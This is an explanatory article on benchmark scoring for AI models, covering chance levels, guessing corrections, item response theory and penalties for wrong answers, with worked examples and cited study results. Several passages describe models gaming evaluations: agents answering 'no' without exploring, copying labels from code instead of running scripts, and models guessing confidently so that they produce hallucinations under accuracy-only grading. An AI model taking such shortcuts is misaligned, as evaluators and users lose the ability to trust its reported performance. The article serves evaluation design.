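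The ten models in the study averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro. Less successful guessing explains only a small part of the drop. If the models knew 72% of the answers and guessed the rest, going from four options to ten would lower their scores from 79% to about 75%. The rest of the drop must come from harder questions, more difficulty ruling out wrong options, and faulty options, but we can't tell from the averages how much each contributed.

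Pooling, the method Eltahir and colleagues used, requires no new options because the questions in a group share their existing ones. Pooling five four-option questions lowers the chance of guessing all five right from about one in 1,000 to one in 1.9 million. An option from one question can accidentally be a correct answer to another, so the researchers had language models screen for such cases. Pooling also doesn't help when models can answer a question from general knowledge. On RACE, a reading comprehension test, models that couldn't see the passage kept an average of 57% of their accuracy with the original options and 63% with pooled options.

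Another way to increase m is to have the agent select every correct option instead of one. Six options allow 63 selections. *CyberSOCEval* (2025), a benchmark for security analysts' work, uses this format for its threat intelligence questions. A guesser that picks a random number of options would score 1.7% on them, while one that always picks two would score 2.9% because two is the most common number of correct options. Both chance levels are low, but a benchmark that reports one should specify how the guesser picks options.

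### Adding "none of the above"

Elimination works because one of the options must be right. *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) removed that certainty by replacing one randomly chosen option in each question with "None of the above". With four options, "None of the above" is the correct answer about a quarter of the time.

The scores of 18 models fell by 7 to 20 points, with an average fall of 12. Qwen2.5-7B went from two points behind Llama-3.1-70B, a model ten times its size, to 12 points behind. The number of options stayed the same, so a blind guess was as likely to succeed as before. The fall therefore has another cause, such as the models' reliance on elimination or a reluctance to choose "None of the above".

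The method doesn't suit questions that require the best answer rather than the only correct one. Removing the best answer makes the second best correct, so "None of the above" is wrong. Elhady and colleagues left such questions, about 20% of MMLU, unchanged. The guidelines for exam writers that Balepur and colleagues use advise against "none of the above" altogether, because it can mislead people who know the subject.

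How an evaluator offers this choice also affects the result. Eltahir and colleagues removed the correct answers to two of the five questions in each QuALITY group. When the instructions only allowed "none" as an answer, Qwen3-32B gave some other answer to 99% of the unanswerable questions. When each question had its own list of options that included "none of these", the figure fell to 52%. But Qwen3-32B also chose "none of these" for 11% of the questions that did have an answer, up from 0%.

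### Questions that must all be right

An evaluator can also ask several linked questions and give credit only if every answer is right. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs*, did this when they adapted 20 psychological tests of vision for AI models. It lowered the average chance level from 22.47% to 2.89%. They changed the tests in several ways:

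- They turned a five-option question into five yes-or-no questions, one per option. The chance of getting all five right by flipping coins is 0.5^5, or 3.1%, instead of 20%.
- They asked whether figure A matches figure B, whether A differs from B, and both questions again with the figures swapped. The chance level is 0.5^4, or 6.25%, and a model that always answers "yes" fails.
- They asked which building lies on the shortest route across a map, then asked again with the start and end reversed. The answer is the same, and the chance level falls from 10% to 1%.

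These chance levels assume a separate coin flip for every question, but other ways of guessing can pass more often. If a model guesses that two figures match and answers all four versions consistently with that guess, it passes half the time. A model that uses only the fact that one of the five options is right can answer "yes" to each option with a probability of one fifth, which gives it an 8.2% chance of passing. The evaluator can measure the effect of these strategies by running guessers that use them on the linked questions.

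Strict grading also penalises occasional errors heavily. If a model judges 90% of individual yes-or-no questions correctly and its errors are independent, it passes 59% of groups of five and 43% of groups of eight. On a test of finding identical pictures, most models scored between 30% and 60%, far above the 3.1% chance level but well below the human score of 92%. A model would get those scores if it judged roughly 80% to 90% of the individual questions correctly, which sounds much less damning than Yuan and colleagues' interpretation. They treat the scores as evidence that the models lack genuine reasoning.

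Overall, the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 55.9%, and university students scored 78.8% under the same rules. The students also lost points to strict grading, so comparing models with their score is more informative than comparing them with 100%.

### Repeating a question with different choices

In *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025) keep each question the same but shuffle the options, replace a wrong one with "none of the above", or pair the right answer with a single wrong one. A five-option question yields 26 versions. GPT-4o's accuracy on medical exam questions was at least ten percentage points lower when a question counted as correct only if the model answered every version correctly.

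The group also proposes a combined score, which multiplies ordinary accuracy by a measure of consistency. Consistency is 1 minus the gap between ordinary accuracy and the share of questions answered correctly in every version. A random guesser on four-option questions has an ordinary accuracy of 25% and almost never gets every version right, so its combined score is about 0.25 × 0.75, or 19%. The share of questions answered correctly in every version is less inflated by guessing, because a random guesser scores close to zero on it.

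Shuffling catches an agent that favours a position or a letter, but not one that always picks the longest or most technical-sounding option, because that agent makes the same choice in every version. Running an agent on every version is also expensive. Yao and colleagues paid $0.61 for a run of a τ-bench shop task, and at that price 26 versions would cost about $16 per task.

### Requiring evidence from the environment

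A grader can require proof that an exploring agent saw the evidence it needed. Garg and colleagues generated their questions from records of the rooms, objects and camera views in each environment, so they could trace every answer to the views that support it. A program could use such records to check whether a supporting view appears in the log before the answer. In the CORE-Bench task, a grader could similarly check that the agent had run all three scripts.

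A log check shows only that the agent had access to the evidence. The agent might run the scripts and still copy the labels from the code. On Garg and colleagues' questions about which rooms the agent had visited, the model scored 59.5% when given the correct views, partly because it counted the images it received. The records can also be wrong, and for one type of question the listed views were not enough to determine the answer.

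Pairing tasks, as with the refund requests, makes a stronger test. The agent explores two copies of the house that differ only in whether a window is open, and it must answer correctly in both to pass. An agent that always answers "no" then fails every pair, however rare open windows are. An agent that flips a coin in each house passes 25% of the pairs, and requiring it to pass two pairs lowers its chance to about 6%. This method takes at least twice as many runs, and it works only if nothing else, such as a room label or the wording of the question, reveals which copy the agent is in.

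The evaluator can also ask for a detail that is hard to guess, such as which window is open and what is on the sill. This only works when the answer is "yes", since an agent that finds nothing has no detail to report. To give credit for a "no", the grader has to check the log to confirm that the agent searched every place it should have.

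## How scores are corrected for chance

An agent that solves a share κ of the questions and guesses on the rest has an expected score of κ + (1 − κ)/m. An evaluator can work backwards from the score to estimate κ. If p is the pass rate and c is the chance level, which is 1/m when all the answers are equally likely, then

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c)

This estimate, called the chance-corrected score, is 0 for an agent at the chance level and 1 for an agent that gets everything right. The agent that solved 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions and scored 65% has a corrected score of (0.65 − 0.50)/0.50, or 30%. With four options per question, its expected score was 47.5%, which corrects to (0.475 − 0.25)/0.75, also 30%.

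### The examination rule

Examiners have used a version of this correction since the early 1900s. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, explains the original reasoning. On four-option questions about one blind guess in four succeeds, so every three wrong guesses come with one lucky one. Taking away a point for every three wrong answers cancels the lucky points. With R right answers and W wrong ones, the score is

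R − W/(m − 1)

If an agent gets 55 of 100 four-option questions right and 45 wrong, the examination rule gives it 55 − 45/3 = 40 points out of 100. The chance formula gives the same result: (0.55 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.40.

The two methods agree when the agent answers every question. The share of wrong answers is then 1 − p, so the examination score per question is p − (1 − p)/(m − 1). This simplifies to (mp − 1)/(m − 1), and dividing the top and bottom by m gives (p − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m).

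The examination rule and the chance formula give different results when a test-taker skips questions. In one of Frary's examples, a student answers 25 of 50 five-option questions correctly, gets 12 wrong and leaves 13 blank. The examination rule gives 25 − 12/4 = 22 points, or 44%. The chance formula converts the 50% pass rate to (0.50 − 0.20)/0.80, or 37.5%. This second figure is too low because the pass rate counts the 13 blanks as failures, so the formula deducts for guesses the student never made. If a benchmark lets agents abstain, its evaluators should count wrong answers and abstentions separately and use the examination rule.

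Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, found 21 other scoring rules in 258 sources. Depending on the rule, a student who knows half the answers on a yes-or-no test could expect a score anywhere from 0% to 87.5%, so a corrected score means little unless the evaluator states which rule they used.

### When rankings change

If every question has the same number of options and the agents skip none, the correction can't change the agents' ranking, because it subtracts the same amount from every pass rate and divides the result by the same number. Frary concludes that corrected scores give essentially no new information about which test-taker is better.

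The order can change when m varies. In this example, two agents answer 50 yes-or-no questions and 50 questions with ten options, and the evaluator corrects each group separately before averaging:

| | Yes-or-no questions right | Ten-option questions right | Pass rate | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 60% | 46.7% |
| Agent Y | 35 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 62% | 44.4% |

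Agent X moves ahead because it did better on the yes-or-no questions, which now count for more. The correction subtracts a whole point for each wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, but only a ninth of a point for each wrong answer to a ten-option question. The yes-or-no penalty is larger because those questions are the easiest to guess. An agent guesses correctly on about half of those it can't solve, so each wrong answer represents about two questions it couldn't solve.

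The evaluator could instead correct the overall pass rate, using the average chance level of 30%. Agent X would score 42.9% and agent Y 45.7%, which restores the original order. Correcting each group separately estimates the share of all questions that an agent solved. The overall correction gives less weight to the yes-or-no questions, which also makes the result less noisy.

### Wider error bars

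Dividing by 1 − c also increases the standard error. An agent that passes 60% of 100 independent yes-or-no questions has a standard error of 4.9 points. Its corrected score is 20%, with a standard error of 9.8 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 39%. With four options, the same pass rate becomes 46.7%, and the standard error grows by a third, from 4.9 to 6.5 points.

This doesn't make it harder to compare agents. If another agent passes 65% of the same yes-or-no questions, the gap between the corrected scores is ten points instead of five, but the standard error of the gap doubles too. Printing the corrected score next to the original standard error would make a yes-or-no result look twice as precise as it is. If an evaluator measures c by running a baseline instead of calculating it, any error in c adds to the uncertainty.

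The correction subtracts only the average gain from guessing, so a lucky guesser still scores higher than an unlucky one with the same knowledge. Frary lists the belief that it eliminates lucky gains among the common misconceptions about the method.

### Scores below zero

A blind guesser's corrected score averages zero and falls below zero about half the time. Barrow (2015), in *Outer space*, calculates that the variance of a guesser's score on each question is 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of options. Over 100 questions, the standard deviation of a guesser's corrected score is 10 percentage points with two options and 5 with five.

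These negative scores should stay negative when an evaluator averages them with others. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* documents a public leaderboard for language models that does not do this. One of its tests has three parts, with two, five and three options per question. The program corrects each part's score, replaces negative results with zero and averages the three.

If each part had 100 questions and an evaluator set negative part scores to zero, a blind guesser would average about 4%, 2% and 2.8% on the parts, because its below-chance scores would no longer offset its above-chance ones. Its overall score would average about 3% instead of zero. The bias grows as the parts get smaller. If the evaluator set negative scores to zero on each question, a wrong answer would score 0 and a right one 1, so the average would be the uncorrected pass rate.

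A score far below zero can also be informative, since bad luck can't easily explain it. An agent that understands a set of yes-or-no questions but reverses the two answers would score close to −100%. Replacing that score with zero would make the agent appear to be guessing.

### Whether test-takers either know or guess

The correction assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or picks at random from all the options. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, calls this assumption "usually totally implausible".

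Changing the number of options, m, is one way to test the assumption. If it were true, the corrected score would stay the same, because κ doesn't depend on m. But when Eltahir and colleagues pooled the options from five reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B's corrected score fell from 60.5% to 43.9%. The much stronger Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 94.0% to 91.9%, so the assumption causes little error for that model.

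#### Partial knowledge

Frary gives the example of a student who doesn't know the answers to 15 four-option questions but can rule out one option in each. By guessing among the other three, the student gets five right and ten wrong on average. The corrected score is 5 − 10/3, or 1.67 points, although the student knew none of the answers.

That is 11% of the available points. Ruling out two options in each question would earn 33%, the same as knowing a third of the answers and guessing blindly on the rest. A corrected score therefore doesn't predict how an agent would do if it had to produce the answers without seeing any options. Frary warns against using it as such a prediction and says that only an experiment can establish how the two kinds of test compare.

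#### Confident errors

A test-taker who firmly believes a wrong answer does worse than one who guesses. Frary showed this for all six scoring methods analysed in an earlier paper, *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (1980). Under the examination rule, a confident error on a four-option question scores a third of a point less than a blind guess would on average.

For example, on 100 four-option questions, an agent might know 30 answers, be confidently wrong about 20 and guess on 50. It gets 42.5 right on average, for a corrected score of 23.3%. If it could rule out two options on 20 of its guesses, its corrected score would rise to 30%. That would match the share it knows only because its confident errors and partial knowledge, which both depart from the correction's assumption, happen to cancel.

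Many language model errors don't look like random guesses. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the errors had been independent guesses, voting should have cancelled many of them.

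*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Strong models' mistakes may therefore be even less like guesses than weak models' mistakes. Some of the overlap could come from faulty answer keys, because good models that agree on the right answer will all be marked wrong.

#### Favoured answers

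Models also favour certain positions in the list of options. Fan, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models in *MUSEBENCH*, a benchmark about film, visual art, theatre and games, using 1,407 questions with at least five options. The models chose the first option 30.9% of the time, although it was correct only 15.9% of the time. Open-source models chose it more often (34.9%) than proprietary ones (22.4%).

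Favouring one answer position when guessing doesn't bias the correction if the right answers are spread evenly across positions. An agent that always guesses A on four-option questions is right on a quarter of its guesses, like any other guesser. But an uneven answer key does bias the correction. In the earlier example, two agents each knew half the answers, but the one that guessed the more common letter scored 65% and the other scored 60%. Their corrected scores are 53.3% and 46.7%, although both should be 50%.

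The mix of questions can have the same effect. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the small model Qwen3-0.6B scored 54.8% by answering "yes" almost every time. The usual correction for two options reduces this to 9.6%. The model was right on 99.7% of the questions in one of the four groups and 3.0% in another. Giving the four groups equal weight lowers its score to 51.6%, or 3.3% after correction.

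Weighting can also make the chance level the same for every guessing strategy. *Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels* (2025) does this for medical questions that come with a proposed answer, which the model must either accept or replace with one of the other options. A guesser that always accepts is right only when the proposed answer is correct. With five options, giving the questions with correct proposals one fifth of the total weight and the rest four fifths makes the chance level 20%, however often the guesser accepts.

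#### What studies of human exams found

Psychometricians knew about most of these problems long before language models existed. Freeman (1952), in *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, discussed partial knowledge, the ability to eliminate options and a preference for certain positions. Diamond and Evans (1973) reviewed the research again in *The Correction for Guessing* and, according to Frary, found a wide range of seemingly contradictory results. Frary concludes that the benefits and harms of correcting for guessing have generally been minimal.

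Lord offered a better justification that doesn't rely on the know-or-guess assumption. As *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring* explains, Lord considered test-takers who skip only the questions they would otherwise answer completely at random. Their corrected scores measure ability more precisely than a count of right answers, because a skipped question adds no random variation to the score.

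The evidence for this condition is mixed. Several studies that Frary cites found that people did better than chance when they went back to questions they had skipped, so they had partly known the answers. A large study by Angoff and Schrader found no such advantage, but a later reanalysis disputed its conclusion for one phase of the experiment. Lord's argument also doesn't apply to a benchmark where agents answer every question. There the correction changes the scale but can't make the measurement more precise.

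### Other ways to set the chance level

An evaluator can set c higher than 1/m if some answers are more common than others. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) sets c to the highest score a model could get by always giving the same answer, so a model that ignores its input can't get a corrected score above zero on average. If "no" is the right answer to 70% of yes-or-no questions, c is 0.70 instead of 0.50.

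#### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of agreement between two people who sort the same items into categories. It has the same form as the chance-corrected score, but it calculates the chance level from how often each person uses each category. To score an agent, an evaluator can treat the answer key as one of the two people. For yes-or-no questions, the chance level is then

(share of "yes" in the key × share of "yes" from the agent) + (share of "no" in the key × share of "no" from the agent)

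If 70% of the right answers are "no" and an agent always answers "no", the chance level is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The agent's pass rate is also 0.7, so its kappa is zero.

The table compares the three corrections for two agents that each solve 30% of these questions. On the rest, one agent always answers "no" and the other flips a coin.

| | Answers "no" when unsure | Flips a coin when unsure |
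|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 79% | 65% |
| Corrected with c = 1/m | 58% | 30% |
| Corrected with the best constant answer | 30% | −17% |
| Cohen's kappa | 38% | 26% |

Correcting with 1/m gives the true figure for the agent that flips a coin, and correcting with the best constant answer gives it for the agent that answers "no". Each correction is badly wrong for the other agent. Kappa is never exactly right here, but it is off by at most eight points, so an evaluator who doesn't know how an agent guesses might reasonably prefer it.

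One drawback of kappa is that its chance level depends on the agent's answers, so two agents with the same pass rate can have different kappas. Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when one category dominates. In *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark on data from industrial robots, three language models graded 6,617 written answers. Pairs of models gave the same grade 91.5% of the time on average, but Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two graders, was only 0.60. Most of the answers were wrong, so two graders assigning grades at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 79% of the time.

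#### The three-parameter model

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that exam designers use to estimate the ability of test-takers and the properties of questions together. In its three-parameter model, the probability that a person with ability θ answers a question correctly is

c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers, and c is the lowest success rate, set by guessing. This is the guessing formula with κ replaced by a curve that rises with ability. If c is 0.25, a very weak test-taker succeeds 25% of the time, and one whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time.

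The model estimates a separate floor for each question from the results of weak test-takers. The floor can be higher than 1/m if an option is obviously wrong, or lower if people who don't know the right answer pick a tempting wrong one. This accounts for some of the partial knowledge and confident errors that the simpler correction leaves out.

Estimating the floors reliably requires many test-takers, including weak ones. An exam board may have thousands, but a benchmark may have results from only a few dozen AI models, many of which make the same mistakes. The statistical model also gives each question the same floor for every test-taker, although one agent may favour option A when guessing and another may favour option D.

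METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses a simpler, related model. It estimates an agent's time horizon, which is how long a human professional takes to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. For multiple-choice benchmarks, the formula includes a chance parameter. Without it, the predicted pass rate would fall towards zero on the longest tasks, even though a guesser passes a quarter of four-option questions however long they take a person.

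### Two benchmarks that correct for chance

*FactoryBench* needs a correction because it mixes answer formats. Some questions have three or four options, and others ask for four true-or-false judgements, a ranking of four items, or a number. A raw score of 50% is no better than chance on the true-or-false judgements but well above chance on a four-option question. The benchmark subtracts the chance level for each format and keeps negative scores.

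Numerical answers earn full credit within a margin of one twelfth of the sensor's usual range and half credit within twice that margin. A guess drawn uniformly at random from the range earns full credit a sixth of the time and half credit another sixth, so the chance level is 1/6 + 1/12, or 25%.

To check these chance levels, the developers ran a baseline without a language model. It chose at random on multiple-choice questions and fitted a straight line to the sensor data on numerical ones. After correction, it scored +4.3% on questions about the robot's current state, −0.2% on questions about the effects of an event, and +6.2% on questions about what would have happened under different conditions.

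The last figure is an average of very different results. The baseline scored +37.2% on questions that ask for the path a signal would have taken, and −17.8% on another type. The formula's chance level of 25% is too low for the path questions because the signals change gradually, so continuing the recent trend often gives an answer within the margin. The baseline's uncorrected score on these questions was about 53%. *FactoryBench* acknowledges that this inflates every model's average on that level, but keeps the margin so that new results remain comparable with old ones.

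Comparing the models with the baseline also shows that a positive score doesn't necessarily reflect skill. On questions about the robot's current state, GPT-5.1 scored +3.2% and the baseline scored +4.3%. Four of the six models scored below the baseline. With 572 questions, guessing alone would move a score by about two points, so GPT-5.1 and the baseline are effectively tied. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at +11.8%, is clearly ahead of both.

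Correcting for chance is simpler in MuseBench, where single-answer questions have four to eight options. Fan and colleagues correct each question separately, so a wrong answer scores −1/3 with four options and −1/7 with eight. Random guessing should then average zero, and their random guesser scores 0.02% overall and within 0.06 points of zero in all four categories.

The benchmark's headline accuracy is not corrected this way. It also includes questions with several right answers, where an agent must select exactly the right set, and a random guesser scores 13.55% on the two kinds combined. Using that figure as the chance level would lower the accuracy of the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 64.6% to about 59%. The weakest model, TimeChat, would drop further, from 14.4% to about 1%.

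One model, GLM-4.5v, has negative corrected scores on visual art (−2.97%) and games (−4.34%). The standard error is about 1.3 points for all the single-answer questions together and roughly twice that for one category, so both scores are consistent with guessing. Its average over the four categories is 5.6%, but would be 7.4% if the two negative scores were set to zero.

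## How penalties for wrong answers change the incentive to guess

The examination rule takes off 1/(m − 1) points for each wrong answer. If an evaluator applies it without telling the test-takers beforehand, it only rescales the scores, as the chance correction does. Test-takers who know about the rule in advance can respond by skipping questions they would otherwise have guessed.

A larger deduction shows how much this second effect can matter. Suppose an agent solves 30 of 100 four-option questions and has no idea about the other 70. If it guesses on those, it gets about 17.5 right and 52.5 wrong. With a full point off for each wrong answer, it scores about −5 (47.5 − 52.5). If it knows about the deduction and abstains on all 70, it scores 30, even though it knows no more of the answers.

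### Why guessing always pays under right-or-wrong grading

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including an abstention. If an agent's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so abstaining never beats answering.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove the slightly stronger result that abstaining is strictly worse than the best guess, however unsure the agent is. They assume that a question has a finite number of plausible answers and that at least one of them is right. The probabilities the agent gives to these answers then add up to at least 1, so at least one is above zero and the most likely answer has a positive expected score.

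OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. If it guesses, it has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Guessing on 3,650 such questions would earn it about ten points, compared with none for admitting ignorance, but would also produce about 3,640 false statements.

Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that benchmarks help keep them common, because developers use scores to choose training data, methods and finished models. The group examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade chat replies on a ten-point scale, but under its grading instructions, an honest "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 points and a reply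 with factual errors 5 or 6.

The group also ran two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini's accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but it gave 56 more wrong answers per 100 questions. If a correct answer earns one point, deducting only about a twelfth of a point per wrong answer would make their scores equal. OpenAI had published figures showing the same pattern in a separate run, where o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong.

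### From a penalty to a threshold

Now suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. Answering earns, on average,

p − (1 − p)L

This is more than zero when p(1 + L) is greater than L, which means

p > L/(1 + L) = t

Answering beats abstaining when the probability of being right is above the correctness threshold, t. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. An evaluator who chooses the threshold first can calculate the penalty, L, as L = t/(1 − t).

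*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that preceded the 2026 paper, lists the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2. This is a misprint, because the preprint's formula gives 0.75/0.25, or 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.

An evaluator can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving t points for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, answering is worthwhile only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns this scale into the one with penalties, so the best choice is the same on both.

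The number of questions an agent should answer therefore depends on L. Suppose it has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, a 60% chance on each of another 30 and a 20% chance on each of the last 30. The table shows its average total score under three policies.

| Policy | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all 100 | 62 | 24 | −52 | −280 |
| Answer the 70 likeliest | 56 | 42 | 14 | −70 |
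| Answer the 40 likeliest | 38 | 36 | 32 | 20 |

Answering everything is best when errors carry no penalty, answering 70 is best when L is 1, and answering 40 is best when L is 3 or 9. An agent that doesn't know the penalty has to pick one of these policies, and each does badly under some penalty. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that when a benchmark doesn't state its threshold, no model can be best in general unless it is always right. One model could be the best at every threshold if the benchmark stated it.

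### Penalties in human examinations

Putting the examination rule's penalty, L = 1/(m − 1), into the threshold formula gives t = 1/m, which is the chance that a blind guess is right. A blind guess therefore neither gains nor loses points on average. But a student who has ruled out two of four options still gains a third of a point on average by answering, and so should guess.

The examination rule deducts a full point for a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, the largest deduction it makes. A blind guess still neither gains nor loses points on average, so even a slight reason to favor one answer makes answering worthwhile.

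Even a heavy penalty may not deter an agent from answering without looking if its guesses are usually right. If only one house in ten has an open window, the agent that always reports "no open window" is right 90% of the time. It averages 0.8 points per house when the penalty L is 1 and 0.6 when L is 3, and it breaks even only when L reaches 9.

Penalties for wrong answers have a long history in large public exams. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the Mathematical Association of America's contests, and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE tests. The instructions state the grading rule, so candidates can work out when a guess is worthwhile.

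But candidates differ in how willing they are to gamble. Suppose two students with the same knowledge can each rule out two of the four options on 20 questions. One guesses on all 20 and gains 6.7 points on average under the examination rule. The other dislikes losing points, leaves all 20 blank and gains nothing. The psychologists David Budescu and Maya Bar-Hillel objected that a penalised score also measures willingness to take risks. The SAT dropped its penalty in 2016. Without a penalty, everybody's best strategy is to answer every question.

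The objection is weaker for AI models. An exam is supposed to measure what a student knows, so boldness distorts the result. But a model's readiness to guess affects the company that deploys it, so the company has good reason to want that measured. A single penalised score mixes knowledge with readiness to guess, and a reader can't separate them unless the evaluator also publishes the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

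### Stating the penalty in the question

Many earlier tests of hallucination deducted points for errors without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rule with each question. For ordinary right-or-wrong grading, the stated rule might be that "only fully correct answers receive credit (so make your best guess if unsure)". With a penalty, the rule would give the points for each outcome and the resulting confidence threshold for answering.

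Stating the rule reversed the accuracy ranking of the two small models. When the instructions told them to guess, GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5% and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, just above o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had been behind only because it abstained. Abstaining had also been sensible, since about 6 of the roughly 62 extra answers per 100 questions were right and 56 were wrong.

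#### The experiment with four models

The group's main experiment tests which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. The method is a consistency check in which the model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one; otherwise it abstains.

The researchers tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They first used closed rubrics, where the question comes without a scoring rule, and then open rubrics with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, expressed as rewards for abstaining. Each table cell gives the average score per question, first without the check and then with it.

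| | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy, shown in the first column, because accuracy counts the right answers lost but not the wrong answers avoided. The first two columns together show that Gemini 3 Pro got about 71 of every 100 questions right and 28 wrong without the check, and 61 right and 9 wrong with it. The check therefore prevented 19 wrong answers but lost 10 right ones, which is worthwhile for anyone who thinks an error does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

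Even a penalty that the models don't know about reverses this, as the second column shows. Telling them about it helps further because they adapt. With a penalty of 1 and no consistency check, all four models scored higher when the question stated the rule, and Grok 4 went from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5 also adapted in the other direction, and its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the rubric included an instruction to guess.

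The researchers instructed the model never to abstain when the penalty was zero, so they replaced the check with a prompt to pick the better of its two answers. The gains of one or two points in the third column therefore come from having a second attempt. They still show that a system given the scoring rule can switch between abstaining and guessing, and so avoid losing accuracy when only accuracy counts.

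#### Overconfidence at higher penalties

With a penalty L of 3 or 9 for each wrong answer, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so a program that abstained on every question would have beaten them. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at L = 3, and fewer than 90% at L = 9. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. The consistency check improved their scores at these penalties too.

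Announcing a penalty gives a model a reason not to guess, but the model also has to recognise which of its answers are doubtful. The consistency check helps because disagreement between two attempts is a sign of doubt that the model's single answers did not show.

The experiment used one set of short questions, and Kalai and colleagues ran the models at their default settings without tuning them or adjusting for cost, so the table is a poor guide to which model is best. All four models also now have stronger successors. More importantly, although the results show that a cautious system would score better under open rubrics, they don't show that developers would respond by building one, or that a model trained under such scoring would hallucinate less.

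### Penalised scores in use

Anthropic reports a net score for factual questions, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the same as a penalty of 1, so guessing raises the expected score when an answer is more than 50% likely to be right. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists 60.1% right and 12.9% unsure on 100Q-Hard, a set of difficult questions. The other 27.0% must have been wrong, so the net score is about 33.

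Models with similar net scores can behave differently. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. A hypothetical model that gets 60% right and 20% wrong has the same net score, 40, as one that gets 70% right and 30% wrong, but the second makes 50% more errors.

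Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the same kind of score for AA-Omniscience, its benchmark of factual questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The score runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models scored above 0 when the benchmark was new, in November 2025, and that Gemini 3 Pro led with 13.

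Scores have since risen a lot. GPT-6 Astra reached 44 on the original version, according to Artificial Analysis. In October 2026 the company released a revised version without the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting now ranks first, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%.

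Those two figures imply that Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and gives a partial answer or none to the remaining 9%. If it gave the same answers, it would score 43 (79 − 36) under a penalty of 3 and −29 (79 − 108) under a penalty of 9. It might abstain more often if the question stated those penalties.

#### What a hallucination rate divides by

AA-Omniscience also has a hallucination rate, which sounds like the share of a model's answers that are false. Artificial Analysis defines it as

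wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted)

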